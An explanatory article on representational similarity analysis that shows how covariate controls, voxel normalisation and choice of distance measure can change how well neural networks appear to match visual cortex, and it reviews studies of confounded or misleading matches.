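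Covariates taken from another neural network carry the greatest risk of removing too much. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* tests whether the brain represents how many calories food appears to contain. It controls separately for colour, for two layers of the network CORnet and for how healthy the food looks. If the calorie effect remains after controlling for a late CORnet layer, the evidence for it is fairly strong, because that layer contains much more than simple image statistics. If the effect disappears, the brain may still represent calories using visual features that CORnet also extracts.

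Wu and Li faced a similar trade-off when they controlled for GIST, which coarsely describes the layout they wanted to find. Controlling for GIST probably also removed some of the walls' effect, so the partial scores may understate how well the wall models fit.

One remedy is variance partitioning, which reports the overlap instead of discarding it. It compares how much variance the network and the covariate explain separately with how much they explain together. In the background example, the network and the pixel matrix each explain 6.25% of the variance in the brain region's ranks, and together they explain 10%. So only the network explains 3.75%, only the pixels explain another 3.75%, and the remaining 2.5% could be attributed to either. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* does this for three models of scenes, which takes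 seven regressions, and also reports partial correlations. The food study also uses this kind of analysis to separate unique from shared variance, and uses its partial correlations only as checks.

Variance partitioning can't determine whether the shared 2.5% of the variance should be attributed to pixel similarity or to the network. Only different images could do that, such as tools on grass and animals on white. But variance partitioning does show how large the shared portion is, which a partial correlation alone does not.

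Removing too much can even create a relation that wasn't there. Suppose a network responds only to the background and a brain region only to the object's position, and the two properties are unrelated in the photographs, so the match score is 0. Pixel similarity reflects both properties, so it might correlate at 0.3 with each system. The partial correlation is then (0 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or −0.10. It is negative because, among pairs with the same pixel similarity, those with more similar backgrounds tend to have less similar object positions. A similar effect may explain why the control for four covariates pushed the scores of Leutenegger's trained networks below zero.

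### When the score rises

A partial correlation can also be higher than the original match score. In the next table, the untrained network's score is fixed at 0.053 and the pixels' correlation with V1 is fixed at 0.020. Only the network's similarity to the pixel matrix changes.

| Correlation between network and pixels | Score after pixel control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0.38 | 0.049 |
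| 0.66 | 0.053 |
| 0.80 | 0.062 |
| 0.90 | 0.080 |

The score falls at first, as expected, reaches the floor at 0.38 (the ratio b/a), and then rises again. A network that closely resembled the pixel matrix would therefore have a better score after the pixel control than before it.

This happens because V1 hardly reflects pixel similarity in these data. If pixel similarity accounts for most of the network's matrix, that part is little more than noise for the comparison with V1, and removing it raises the correlation. Statisticians call this suppression. The effect is larger when the covariate correlates positively with one system and negatively with the other. For example, if the match score is 0.05 and the covariate correlates at 0.3 with the network and −0.1 with the brain region, the partial correlation is 0.084.

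Suppression changes what the score measures, though it isn't an error. The 0.080 in the last row applies to the 19% of the variance in the network's ranks that pixel similarity doesn't predict (1 − 0.9²). The network as a whole still scores 0.053 against V1.

One network's lead over another can also rise and then fall as the researcher adds covariates, so the apparent effect of the control depends on where the researcher stops. In NSD, the network trained with backpropagation led the untrained one in V1 by 0.012. Leutenegger found that controlling for luminance and contrast raised the lead to 0.016, and that adding the coarse luminance picture then lowered it to 0.010.

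### What each result permits one to say

The table lists the possible outcomes of a control. Throughout, "the covariate" means the matrix the researcher used, in the form they used it.

| Score after the control | One may say | One may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to about zero | The covariate is enough to account for the match | The match was spurious. Both systems may represent what the covariate measures |
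| Falls partway | Part of the match overlaps with the covariate | What remains is free of the property that the covariate stands for |
| Hardly changes, and the floor was close to the original score | The covariate is too weakly related to the brain data to explain the match | Other measures of the same property would also fail to explain it |
| Hardly changes, although it could have fallen a long way | The covariate does not explain the match linearly | Simple image properties in general do not explain it |
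| Rises | The covariate was partly hiding a relation between the two matrices | The network as a whole is a better model than its original score suggested |
| Becomes negative | The two systems match less than their relations to the covariate would predict | The two systems represent the images in opposite ways |

The untrained network's result in V1 belongs in the third row. In the revised version of the April study, Leutenegger writes that "none of the results reported above is carried by pixel-level similarity". The evidence is that the same differences between networks were significant with and without the pixel control in all 40 comparisons (every pair of networks in four brain regions). That is a fair reading of the evidence, provided that "pixel-level similarity" means the correlation distance between raw pixel values.

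## How normalisation produced a result that passed the pixel control

The untrained network kept its lead over the backpropagation network in V1 after the pixel control, and about half of that lead after a control for brightness. Neither control could show where the lead came from. Leutenegger found in August 2026 that the lead depends on the size of the input images, and in November that it depends on how the researcher rescales the voxel responses and network activations before computing distances.

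### Input resolution

The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the April study gave them the THINGS photographs at a width of 224 pixels. A first-layer filter is 3 pixels wide, which is about 9% of the width of the small images and 1.3% of the width of the large ones, so it responds to much finer detail in the large images.

In the August follow-up, Leutenegger ran the networks at six image sizes without retraining them. At 32 pixels the untrained network's lead over the backpropagation network was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.009. The lead grew with every increase in size and reached +0.030 at 224 pixels. Most of this growth came from a fall in the backpropagation network's match score, from 0.046 to 0.023. The untrained network's score rose only from 0.045 to 0.053.

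Larger images contain more detail, and they also give the network more positions to average over. To separate the two effects, Leutenegger shrank every photograph to 32 pixels and then enlarged it. The lead at 224 pixels was still +0.035, so it didn't require the extra detail. The lead was already +0.032 when the photographs were 64 pixels wide, which suggests that adding positions beyond that width mattered little.

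ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny (a transformer) both matched V1 better at low resolution, even though both were trained on 224-pixel photographs. ResNet-50's match fell from 0.031 to 0.023 as the images got larger, and Swin-Tiny's fell from 0.056 to 0.037. The effect therefore can't be explained by trained networks doing worse at sizes they weren't trained on. Three other explanations also failed, and the August study did not identify the cause.

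### Two ways to subtract a mean

The November study traced the result to normalisation, a routine step. The brain data can be laid out as a table with one row per image and one column per voxel. A researcher can then subtract either the mean of each row, which is an image's average response across voxels, or the mean of each column, which is a voxel's average response across images.

People often confuse rescaling each row to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with subtracting the column means. A blog post, *mean pattern subtraction confusion* (2018), explains the difference with a small example. Rescaling the rows leaves every correlation between images unchanged but alters the Euclidean distances. Subtracting the column means leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged but can alter the correlations a great deal.

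Voxels differ in their average response and in how much their responses vary, so researchers commonly normalise the columns by subtracting each voxel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They have to choose which trials to compute the mean and standard deviation over. In April, Leutenegger used all 9,840 trials from a participant's twelve sessions, although the 720 photographs in the analysis came from one session.

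After this step, a voxel's responses average zero over the twelve sessions, but usually not within a single session. In the session with the 720 photographs, some voxels averaged above zero and others below. These averages form a profile across the voxels that is part of the voxel pattern for each photograph.

### How a common profile makes distance depend on amplitude

For example, two images might evoke the patterns (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) in four voxels. These patterns are uncorrelated, so their correlation distance is 1. Adding the profile (3, 3, −3, −3) to both gives (4, 2, −2, −4) and (4, 2, −4, −2). Their correlation rises to 0.9 and their distance falls to 0.1, although the difference between them is unchanged.

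If the profile were equally strong in every pattern, it would lower all the distances by a similar factor and hardly change their ranks. But it is stronger in the patterns for some images than for others. With a third as much of the profile, the two patterns would be (2, 0, 0, −2) and (2, 0, −2, 0), and their distance would be 0.5, which is five times as large even though the difference between the patterns is the same.

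An image's response amplitude, g, is the cosine between its voxel pattern and the average pattern of all the images. In the example it is 0.95 for the strong patterns and 0.71 for the faint ones. If s is the correlation between what is left of two patterns after removing the profile from each, their correlation distance is

1 − gᵢgⱼ − s √[(1 − gᵢ²)(1 − gⱼ²)].

The term gᵢgⱼ depends only on the two amplitudes. All other information about which images evoke similar patterns is in s, and the square root shrinks the contribution of s as the common profile becomes more prominent. The square root is only 0.1 for the two strong patterns. A strong common profile therefore adds amplitude differences to the matrix and suppresses most other differences.

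Leutenegger measured how much this matters by correlating V1's dissimilarity matrix with a matrix computed from the amplitudes alone. With unnormalised voxel responses, the correlation was 0.88 in NSD and 0.71 in THINGS-720. With voxels normalised within each session, it was 0.07 and 0.02. With the normalisation used in April, it was 0.22.

Amplitude depends partly on the photographs. In the April data, it correlated at 0.22 to 0.28 with contrast energy, the total squared response of a set of Gabor filters, and at −0.15 to −0.20 with brightness. This may be why controlling for brightness removed some of the lead. The pixel control was unlikely to do so, because the correlation distance between two pictures does not depend on their contrast.

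### The lead under each normalisation

The next table shows the untrained network's lead in V1 under three ways of normalising the voxels. All values use single presentations, correlation distance and unnormalised network activations, as in April.

| Image set | Raw responses | Normalised over all sessions | Normalised within each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS-720 | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
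| THINGS test photographs | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

The +0.030 in the first row is the published result. Normalising each session separately reduces it to +0.005, and not normalising at all more than triples it.

The middle column shows why the choice of session mattered so much. The test photographs appeared in all twelve THINGS sessions, and the NSD scenes were spread over 30. Averaging over so many sessions largely cancels the session profiles, so normalising over the whole experiment worked about as well as normalising within sessions. Only THINGS-720, whose photographs were all shown in one session, kept a profile that favoured the untrained network.

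Leutenegger first suspected drift between runs within the session, because subtracting each run's average reduced the lead to +0.007. But that subtraction removes both the session's average profile and each run's deviation from it. Removing only the session profile reduced the lead to +0.005, while removing only the run deviations raised it slightly, to +0.035, so drift between runs wasn't the cause.

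The NSD result in the left column is the best evidence for this account. The trained network was ahead in all eight participants under the normalisation that the NSD documentation recommends. Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network would be ahead with raw responses, and recorded the prediction in version control before downloading them. The untrained network led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight participants. The scenes, scanner and people were different from those in THINGS, so a peculiarity of the THINGS data can't explain the reversal.

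### The network has a profile too

A network layer can have the same problem as the voxels. Some of the first layer's 32 filters respond strongly to nearly every photograph and others respond weakly, so the filters' average responses form a profile that all the photographs share.

When Leutenegger standardised each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the photographs, the lead in THINGS-720 changed from +0.030 to −0.011 (interval −0.017 to −0.005). This put the trained network ahead, even though the voxel responses still contained their profile. Standardising the units also nearly eliminated the leads found with raw voxel responses, leaving +0.002 in THINGS-720 and −0.004 in NSD.

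The lead seems to require a profile in both the network and the voxels. Removing only the network's profile changed the lead to −0.001, and removing only the voxels' profile changed it to +0.006. Both intervals included zero.

The profile is more prominent in the untrained network, where the average activation pattern accounts for 71% of the total squared activation in THINGS-720, compared with 64% for backpropagation. The untrained network's dissimilarity matrix therefore depends more on amplitude. In NSD, it correlated at 0.56 with a matrix of the network's own amplitudes, compared with 0.21 for backpropagation.

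With raw NSD responses, V1's amplitudes correlated at 0.189 with those of the untrained network and at 0.187 with those of the trained one, so neither network is better at predicting which photographs evoke a strong response in V1. Leutenegger had predicted that the untrained network's amplitudes would resemble V1's more closely. The untrained network scores higher because amplitude makes up more of its matrix than of the trained network's, and amplitude also makes up most of V1's matrix.

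Multiplying the correlations gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. V1's matrix correlates at 0.88 with its amplitudes, V1's amplitudes at about 0.19 with the network's, and the network's amplitudes at 0.56 with the untrained network's matrix. If nothing else connected V1 and the network, the match score would be 0.88 × 0.19 × 0.56, or 0.094. For backpropagation it would be 0.034. The difference of 0.06 is in the right direction and about half the size of the actual lead.

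The same mechanism probably explains most of the resolution effect. As the images grew from 32 to 224 pixels, the average pattern's share of the squared activation fell in all five copies of the backpropagation network, and it was lowest for the photographs that had been shrunk and enlarged. The network's match scores with V1 followed the same order. With standardised units, the lead grew by only 0.002 between 32 and 224 pixels, instead of 0.031. However, a related prediction failed for photographs that Leutenegger had filtered to remove coarse or fine detail, so the explanation is incomplete.

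### Controlling for amplitude

If differences in amplitude produced the lead, controlling for amplitude should remove it. The amplitude control needs two covariates, one computed from V1's amplitudes and one from the network's, whereas the pixel control uses the same covariate for both systems.

As with contrast earlier, each covariate can be based on differences, |gᵢ − gⱼ|, or on sums, 2 − gᵢ − gⱼ. The table compares the two forms for the four-voxel example.

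| Pair of images | Correlation distance | Difference form | Sum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One strong, one faint | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Both faint | 0.50 | 0 | 0.59 |

Only the sum form puts the pairs in the same order as the correlation distance. The formula for the distance shows why. When all the amplitudes are fairly close to their average, ḡ, the product gᵢgⱼ is approximately ḡ(gᵢ + gⱼ) − ḡ². The distance then falls as the sum of the amplitudes rises. (The 2 in the sum form only turns similarity into dissimilarity and has no effect on the ranks.)

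This is why, with raw NSD responses, the sum form reduced the untrained network's lead from +0.116 to −0.009, while the difference form reduced it only to +0.048. With the sum form, the untrained network was no longer ahead in any of the eight participants. Someone who used only the difference form would have concluded that amplitude explains a little over half of the result, when it explains essentially all of it.

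Leutenegger chose the sum form after simulations with artificial patterns and before computing how either form related to the real matrices, so the choice is less likely to have been tailored to the result. The control leaves only 23% of the variance in V1's matrix, which correlates at 0.88 with amplitude, so it may remove too much. But normalising within sessions, which involves no regression, gave almost the same answer (−0.012).

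The right form also depends on the normalisation. In the four-voxel example, the strong patterns contain the profile three times and the faint ones once, so their average contains it twice. Subtracting that average from every pattern changes the distance to 0.5 for two strong images or two faint ones, and to 1.5 for one of each. The distances now depend on the difference in amplitude between the two images. In the real data from THINGS-720, after normalisation within sessions, the difference form still correlated at 0.27 with V1's matrix, while the sum form correlated at only 0.02.

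### Twenty-eight analyses of the same question

To find out how much the ranking depends on such choices, Leutenegger combined four ways of normalising the network's units, three distance measures and three ways of normalising the voxels, giving 36 combinations. Subtracting a constant from a voxel or a unit doesn't change Euclidean distance, so the twelve combinations that use it amount to only four different analyses, which leaves 28 in total.

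The table shows the number of analyses in which the 95% interval for the difference between the networks excludes zero. The NSD rows use averages of three presentations.

| Voxel responses at the start | Untrained ahead | Trained ahead | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS-720, normalised as in April | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, normalised within sessions | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, raw | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Only the April method favours the untrained network on raw NSD responses. In THINGS-720, the five analyses that favour it are the April method and the four that use Euclidean distance. With duplicates included, 13 of the 36 combinations would have favoured the untrained network and 9 the trained one, reversing the impression of which network did better.

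These counts show how unusual the published result was, but the analyses aren't independent or equal evidence, because they all use the same images and participants, and some of the methods suit the question better than others. In THINGS-720, switching from correlation distance to cosine distance, which doesn't subtract each pattern's own mean, alone reduced the lead from +0.030 to +0.003.

The problem also appeared when Leutenegger compared trained and untrained versions of six larger networks on THINGS-720, using four of the analyses. For four of these networks, the trained version was clearly ahead in V1 under one analysis and the untrained version was clearly ahead under another.

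The small trained network's lead in LOC was more stable. It was positive in all 36 combinations, though the interval excluded zero in only 20. The April study now carries a note that its central result, the untrained network's lead in V1, is not robust to these choices.

### What remains unexplained

With Euclidean distance, the untrained network still leads by 0.023 in THINGS-720 and is ahead in all three participants. A profile common to all the patterns can't explain this lead, because subtracting it from every pattern leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The lead was the same whether the voxel responses were raw or normalised by either method.

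The lead may be peculiar to the 720 photographs or due to chance. Its interval, 0.004 to 0.041, is not corrected for the number of analyses, and the lead is absent from the single presentations of the THINGS test photographs and from NSD. The first NSD participant showed a lead of +0.013, and Leutenegger predicted that the other seven would show one too, but their average was −0.011 and only one was positive.

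The amplitude control also worked less well in THINGS than in NSD. With raw responses, it reduced the lead in THINGS-720 from +0.100 to +0.021, and the lead remained positive in all three participants. For the test photographs, with responses averaged over twelve presentations, a lead of +0.051 remained. Either something other than amplitude contributes to the lead in these data, or the two amplitude matrices capture amplitude less completely than they do in NSD.

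It is also unclear why normalising within sessions reverses the relation between amplitude and contrast energy. Images with more contrast energy had higher amplitudes in the raw NSD responses (a correlation of 0.26) but lower amplitudes after normalisation (−0.25).

Leutenegger wrote down and tested 88 predictions over the whole project, and 24 failed, including the predictions that brightness and contrast would account for the lead and that the untrained network would match V1's amplitudes more closely. Publishing the failures is to the study's credit, but the 64 successes aren't independent confirmations, because Leutenegger set the thresholds and wrote many of the later predictions after seeing earlier results. The prediction about raw NSD responses carries more weight than most others because it concerned data in a form that the project hadn't yet analysed.

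### Whether to remove the mean pattern

Normalising within sessions makes the lead disappear, but that doesn't prove that normalising is correct. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, advise against subtracting the mean pattern in most cases. Their main objection is that the mean pattern doesn't isolate what all the responses have in common, because each condition's own response contributes to it.

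One simulation modelled a region's responses to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between the halves. All the other correlations were 0.3, including the one between the two house patterns, so the region had no reliable response specific to houses. Subtracting the mean pattern made the two house patterns correlate as strongly as the two face patterns, and made the face patterns correlate negatively with the house patterns. From these results, a researcher could easily have reported a response specific to houses that the region didn't have.

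This is an extreme case, because with only two conditions each one makes up half of the mean, whereas a single photograph in THINGS-720 makes up 1/720 of it. But even with large image sets, a negative correlation after subtracting the mean doesn't show that a region responds to two images in opposite ways. In the four-voxel example, a strong and a faint pattern correlated at 0.67 before the subtraction and at −0.5 afterwards.

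Garrido and colleagues allow an exception when all the conditions are extremely similar, and suggest estimating the common pattern with a separate model. V1's raw responses seem to be such a case, because one common pattern accounts for most of the structure in their dissimilarity matrix.

Some arguments in this debate concern each pattern's mean over voxels rather than each voxel's mean over trials. According to *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, each voxel pools many neurons, which under idealised assumptions exaggerates activity that all the neurons share. Subtracting each pattern's mean over voxels corrects this. The correlation distance already includes that subtraction, so the argument can't settle how to normalise voxels over trials. One of the paper's reviewers objects that if an image really does increase activity throughout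 a region, perhaps because it is arousing, subtracting the mean removes a genuine response. This objection applies to both kinds of mean.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025) argue in *Framed RSA* that this information is worth keeping, because a region's average response is a clue to its function and affects how easily other regions can use its output. Their method adds two artificial patterns to the image set, one with zero in every voxel and one with the same positive value in every voxel. A pattern's squared Euclidean distance from the all-zero pattern is its squared length, and combining this with its distance from the constant pattern gives its mean response. The enlarged dissimilarity matrix therefore records where the patterns lie relative to zero as well as to each other.

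They tested the method on 14 visual regions in the eight NSD participants. For each region in one person, they checked whether its matrix was most similar to the average matrix of the same region in the other seven. Adding the zero pattern made identification more accurate than with ordinary RSA, and adding the constant pattern improved it further. The method was also better at distinguishing the layers of AlexNet across ten separately trained copies.

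These results are a good reason to keep the mean when zero has a clear meaning. In the raw NSD data, zero means no change from the baseline signal, so V1's average profile describes how V1 responds to pictures. In the April study, zero was each voxel's average over twelve sessions. The profile that remained depended on which session the photographs came from, so the argument for keeping regional responses doesn't apply to it.

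Even with raw responses, the match score is a poor way to credit a network for sharing V1's average response. Taylor and Kriegeskorte add the reference patterns explicitly, so a network gains by placing its responses correctly relative to them. In the April method, a network can gain simply because its own profile is prominent, and that prominence can change even when the network's filters stay the same. Leutenegger compared two untrained networks with identical filters but different stored averages and variances for rescaling the filters' outputs. In one participant, their V1 match scores differed by 0.047, and standardising the units reduced the difference to 0.002.

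## What a surviving match shows about shared features

A network may still match a brain region after a researcher has controlled for every simple image property, including any influence that remains after a linear regression. Even then, the two may respond to different features of the images. RSA compares the similarities between images in one system with those in the other, so the match score can be high if those different features are correlated across the image set.

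The table gives invented values for the glossiness and roundness of six objects.

| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 10 |
| Light bulb | 10 | 8 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 |
| Towel | 1 | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 9 |
| Knife | 10 | 1 |

A network that responds only to gloss can match a brain region that responds only to roundness. If the dissimilarity of two objects is the difference between a system's responses to them, the match score for the first four objects is 0.73, because the glossy objects are also the round ones. Replacing the light bulb and the towel with the tennis ball and the knife lowers the score to −0.26, although neither system has changed. Controlling for pixel similarity would lower the 0.73 score only if the pixel matrix reflected gloss or roundness.

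*Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) describes a similar problem in simulated data. The simulation varied how similarly two artificial brain zones responded to the same properties of a stimulus. The match score between the zones stayed flat, as did each zone's match with the stimulus.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems they knew to be different and measured how well the systems in each pair matched (*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*). Their simplest case uses points on a plane instead of images. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

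The first data set had 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units and 76° apart, so points in different clusters are separated by both distance and angle, and the two systems' matrices correlated strongly. The second data set had its centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect and the change between data sets a modulation effect.

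They then did the same with neural networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16, a well-known object recognition network, on small pictures from ten categories and measured how far apart the categories were in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to every picture, whose position indicated the category, and trained other copies on these marked pictures. For some copies, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between categories in the first copy (Spearman's rho above 0.90). For others, the positions were unrelated to those distances or reversed their order.

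The copies trained on pictures marked with a pixel classified those pictures perfectly, but their accuracy fell to about chance without the pixel. The normal network did equally well with and without it, so the copies and the normal network relied on different features. Yet when the pixel positions followed the normal network's categories and both networks received marked pictures, the match score between them was close to the noise ceiling and about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The other two arrangements of pixel positions gave much lower scores, and all three gave low scores without the pixels.

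The choice of test pictures probably contributed to the near-ceiling score. Dujmović and colleagues used 50 pictures, choosing the five from each category whose activations were closest to the category's average, which makes the category structure stand out.

The third study used recordings from IT in two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each picture. They gave each category its own patch position, and placed the patches farther apart for categories that were farther apart in the recordings. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did. The score was significantly lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the distances in the recordings or reversed them.

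This shows that such a match is possible, but not that it is likely, because a search algorithm fitted the positions to the recordings. The monkeys also never saw the patches, so the network was using something that wasn't in their pictures.

The fourth study is more worrying for ordinary research because it did not use brain data to choose its pixel positions. It used a popular set of 92 test pictures with existing human fMRI data from IT. The six categories form a hierarchy, with human and animal faces and bodies on one side and natural and artificial objects on the other. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy, for example by putting the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Across five such arrangements, the networks trained with them matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did. Networks trained with randomly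 placed pixels scored significantly lower.

Many real features probably follow a similar hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in outline, colour and texture, so a network that used only one of these could match a brain region that used another.

A high score required the right distances between categories, and in the pixel networks those distances came from the layout of the pixels. The pixel networks do share categories with IT, but this was not enough for a high score, since the networks with randomly placed pixels also sorted the marked pictures almost perfectly and scored lower.

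The pixel control would probably have missed the difference, because two small patches that don't overlap add about the same mismatch to the pixel matrix whether they are next to each other or in opposite corners. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that can completely remove such confounds when the experimenter doesn't know what they are. They also acknowledge that their studies don't show that confounds of this kind produced any published match.

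### The underdetermination argument

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits several incompatible theories equally well. Grujičić applies this idea to RSA in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. A network explains object recognition mechanistically only if its parts and operations correspond to those in the brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that current networks already meet this requirement, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has proposed a specific mechanism that networks and visual cortex might share. Grujičić replies that RSA can't establish such a correspondence, because different distance measures pick out different mechanisms in the two systems.

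Much can depend on the distance measure. For example, suppose three images evoke the patterns A = (1, 2, 3), B = (2, 4, 6) and C = (2, 3, 1) in three neurons.

| Pair | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 3.7 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 5.1 |

A is identical to B by correlation distance but closer to C by Euclidean distance. Correlation distance would suit a mechanism in which later stages use only the relative activity of the neurons, and Euclidean distance would suit one in which the overall strength of the activity also matters. Grujičić argues that nothing in current practice determines which measure is relevant to recognising objects, so a match under either one can't show how the brain recognises them.

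The argument applies well to the V1 results from THINGS-720, where switching from correlation to cosine distance almost eliminated the untrained network's lead. It is less convincing as a claim about a permanent limit. If people can tell apart two images whose patterns in a region differ only in strength, later stages probably use strength, and a measure that ignores it leaves out relevant information. Behavioural experiments could therefore help researchers choose between distance measures.

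Grujičić also argues more broadly that these networks are too idealised, and built with too little theory, to show even how the brain might possibly recognise objects. Some researchers avoid both objections by treating networks like laboratory animals, as convenient systems for finding hypotheses that they then test in the brain. On that view, a match is a reason to look further, which seems sensible.

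### Whether the geometry is enough

RSA compares the geometry of two systems' responses, meaning the distances between responses within each system, and deliberately ignores how each system produces them. Its defenders usually argue that it was never meant to identify mechanisms. Dujmović and colleagues largely accept this. They consider RSA useful for testing explicit hypotheses, such as whether brightness explains the differences between responses, and object only to using it to infer mechanisms.

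But many of the conclusions that made RSA results famous are about mechanism. Cichy and colleagues, for example, attributed the brain's processing hierarchy to the demands of categorising objects, which is a claim about how that hierarchy arises. Someone who defends RSA by limiting its claims to representational geometry has to give up that inference or support it with other evidence.

A bolder defence holds that the geometry is the representation. On this view, which philosophers call holism, a mental state gets its meaning from its relations to other states in the same system, so two systems with the same distances represent the world alike by definition. But even a holist has to specify the images, because the gloss network and the roundness region would share representations for one set of four objects but not for the other.

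A more technical defence is that the geometry determines what later stages can read out. Suppose that the Euclidean distances between patterns are exactly the same in the brain region and the network. Then one set of patterns is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, apart from a shift that only adds a constant to any readout. Let X be the table of brain responses, with one row per image, and XR the table of network activations, where R is the rotation. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the responses, so the weights w give Xw in the brain. In the network, the weights Rᵀw give

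XRRᵀw = Xw,

which is the same output for every image. Any category that a linear readout can extract from one system can therefore also be extracted from the other, and just as reliably if the noise is equal in all directions.

Match scores reflect only the order of the distances between patterns, not their sizes. For example, three patterns might lie on a straight line in one system, with neighbours 1 apart and the two ends 2 apart. In another system, they might form a triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1.2. The order is the same, so the match score is 1, but a linear readout with a threshold can separate the middle pattern from the other two only in the triangle.

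The guarantee also applies only to the images tested. In the VGG-16 study, a readout could sort the marked pictures using either network, but without the marking pixels it would work with only one.

A low match score also doesn't show that two systems compute different things. In a linear network, you can multiply the weights into one hidden unit by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten. The output stays the same, but the distances between the hidden patterns change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) took a random walk through networks that computed the same function and found that the correlations between their similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably. The correlations were stable only when an extra constraint allowed just one similarity matrix for each function.

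Training can have a similar effect in nonlinear networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks both computed whether sums of their inputs were odd or even. They looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

### More images and more networks

Another reply is that a coincidence between features shouldn't persist across many different images, and that comparing many networks should eliminate the wrong networks. The pixel studies partly support this, since the false matches disappeared when the pixels moved. Two large comparisons from 2021 took this approach with human fMRI.

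In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 networks with fMRI data from three experiments, which had 6, 10 and 6 participants. They averaged the responses to different pictures from the same category. The real-world categories included faces, cars, chairs and elephants. Some versions of the pictures had equalised brightness and spatial frequencies, while others contained only fine or only coarse detail. The third experiment added nine categories of artificial objects.

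They divided each score by the lower noise bound and squared the result to express the match as a share of the explainable variance. For real objects, several networks reached the bound in early visual areas, including with the equalised pictures. No network reached it in higher regions that respond to objects, where the best explained about 60% of the explainable variance (a score of 77% of the bound). One mismatch was that faces and bodies evoked very different patterns in these regions but similar ones in the networks' higher layers.

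With artificial objects, no network reached the bound, even in V1 and V2. The match had survived a control for image statistics, made in the images themselves instead of by regression, but it did not generalise. This suggests that testing with varied images does rule out some apparent matches.

However, the full match in early areas was weaker evidence than it sounds. The test found no significant shortfall from the bound, but it had only a handful of participants and 28 pairs from eight categories.

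Adding networks proved less informative than adding images. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures with IT responses from 24 people to 62 pictures. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million adjustable weights. Storrs and colleagues tested each network before and after training on object recognition, and with and without fitting. Fitting meant reducing every layer to 100 components, then weighting the components, and then the layers, to predict the brain matrix as well as possible. They evaluated each network on pictures and people not used for fitting, so overfitting can't explain the results.

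Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. After training and fitting, all nine architectures did equally well. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared features, such as many layers of local filters, matter more than their differences.

That may be right, but a comparison too coarse to detect differences that matter would give the same result. The large effect of fitting also shows that a network can contain suitable features in the wrong proportions. Those proportions lower its ordinary match score, but fitting may give the network so much freedom that its score no longer distinguishes it from competing networks.

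### Recovering a known model

Brain data make it hard to test whether a comparison can find the right network, because nobody knows which network is right. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore simulated experiments in which they did know. They used human judgements from the THINGS odd-one-out task instead of fMRI. In this task, people see three object pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the others. A network can make the same choice by finding the most similar pair and picking the remaining picture.

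Avitan and Golan took 20 varied networks and fitted a linear transformation of each one's final layer to 4.5 million human choices. They adjusted the randomness of the predictions until the simulated choices varied as much as the human choices, which matched the majority 67.8% of the time. They then used one network to generate artificial choices, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which predicted new choices best. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, 30 with each network as the source. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time.

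| Networks compared | Simulated choices used for fitting | Source correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A few thousand | Less than 20% |
| 20 | 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 20 | 4.2 million | Less than 80% |
| 30 | 4.2 million | About 70% |

The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated. Even broad conclusions were unreliable. With 30 networks, the top-ranked network had the same type of training objective as the network that generated the data in only 73.7% of cases, and the same type of architecture in 70.3%. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help.

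The networks that changed most during fitting were among the hardest to recover, which suggests that fitting erased some of the differences. Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting human choices. This trade-off favours ordinary match scores, which involve no fitting. They also have support from Schütt and colleagues, who, as Avitan and Golan note, told brain regions apart with unfitted RSA in realistic simulations based on fMRI data. It is unclear how severe the trade-off is for brain recordings, which are continuous and have many dimensions.

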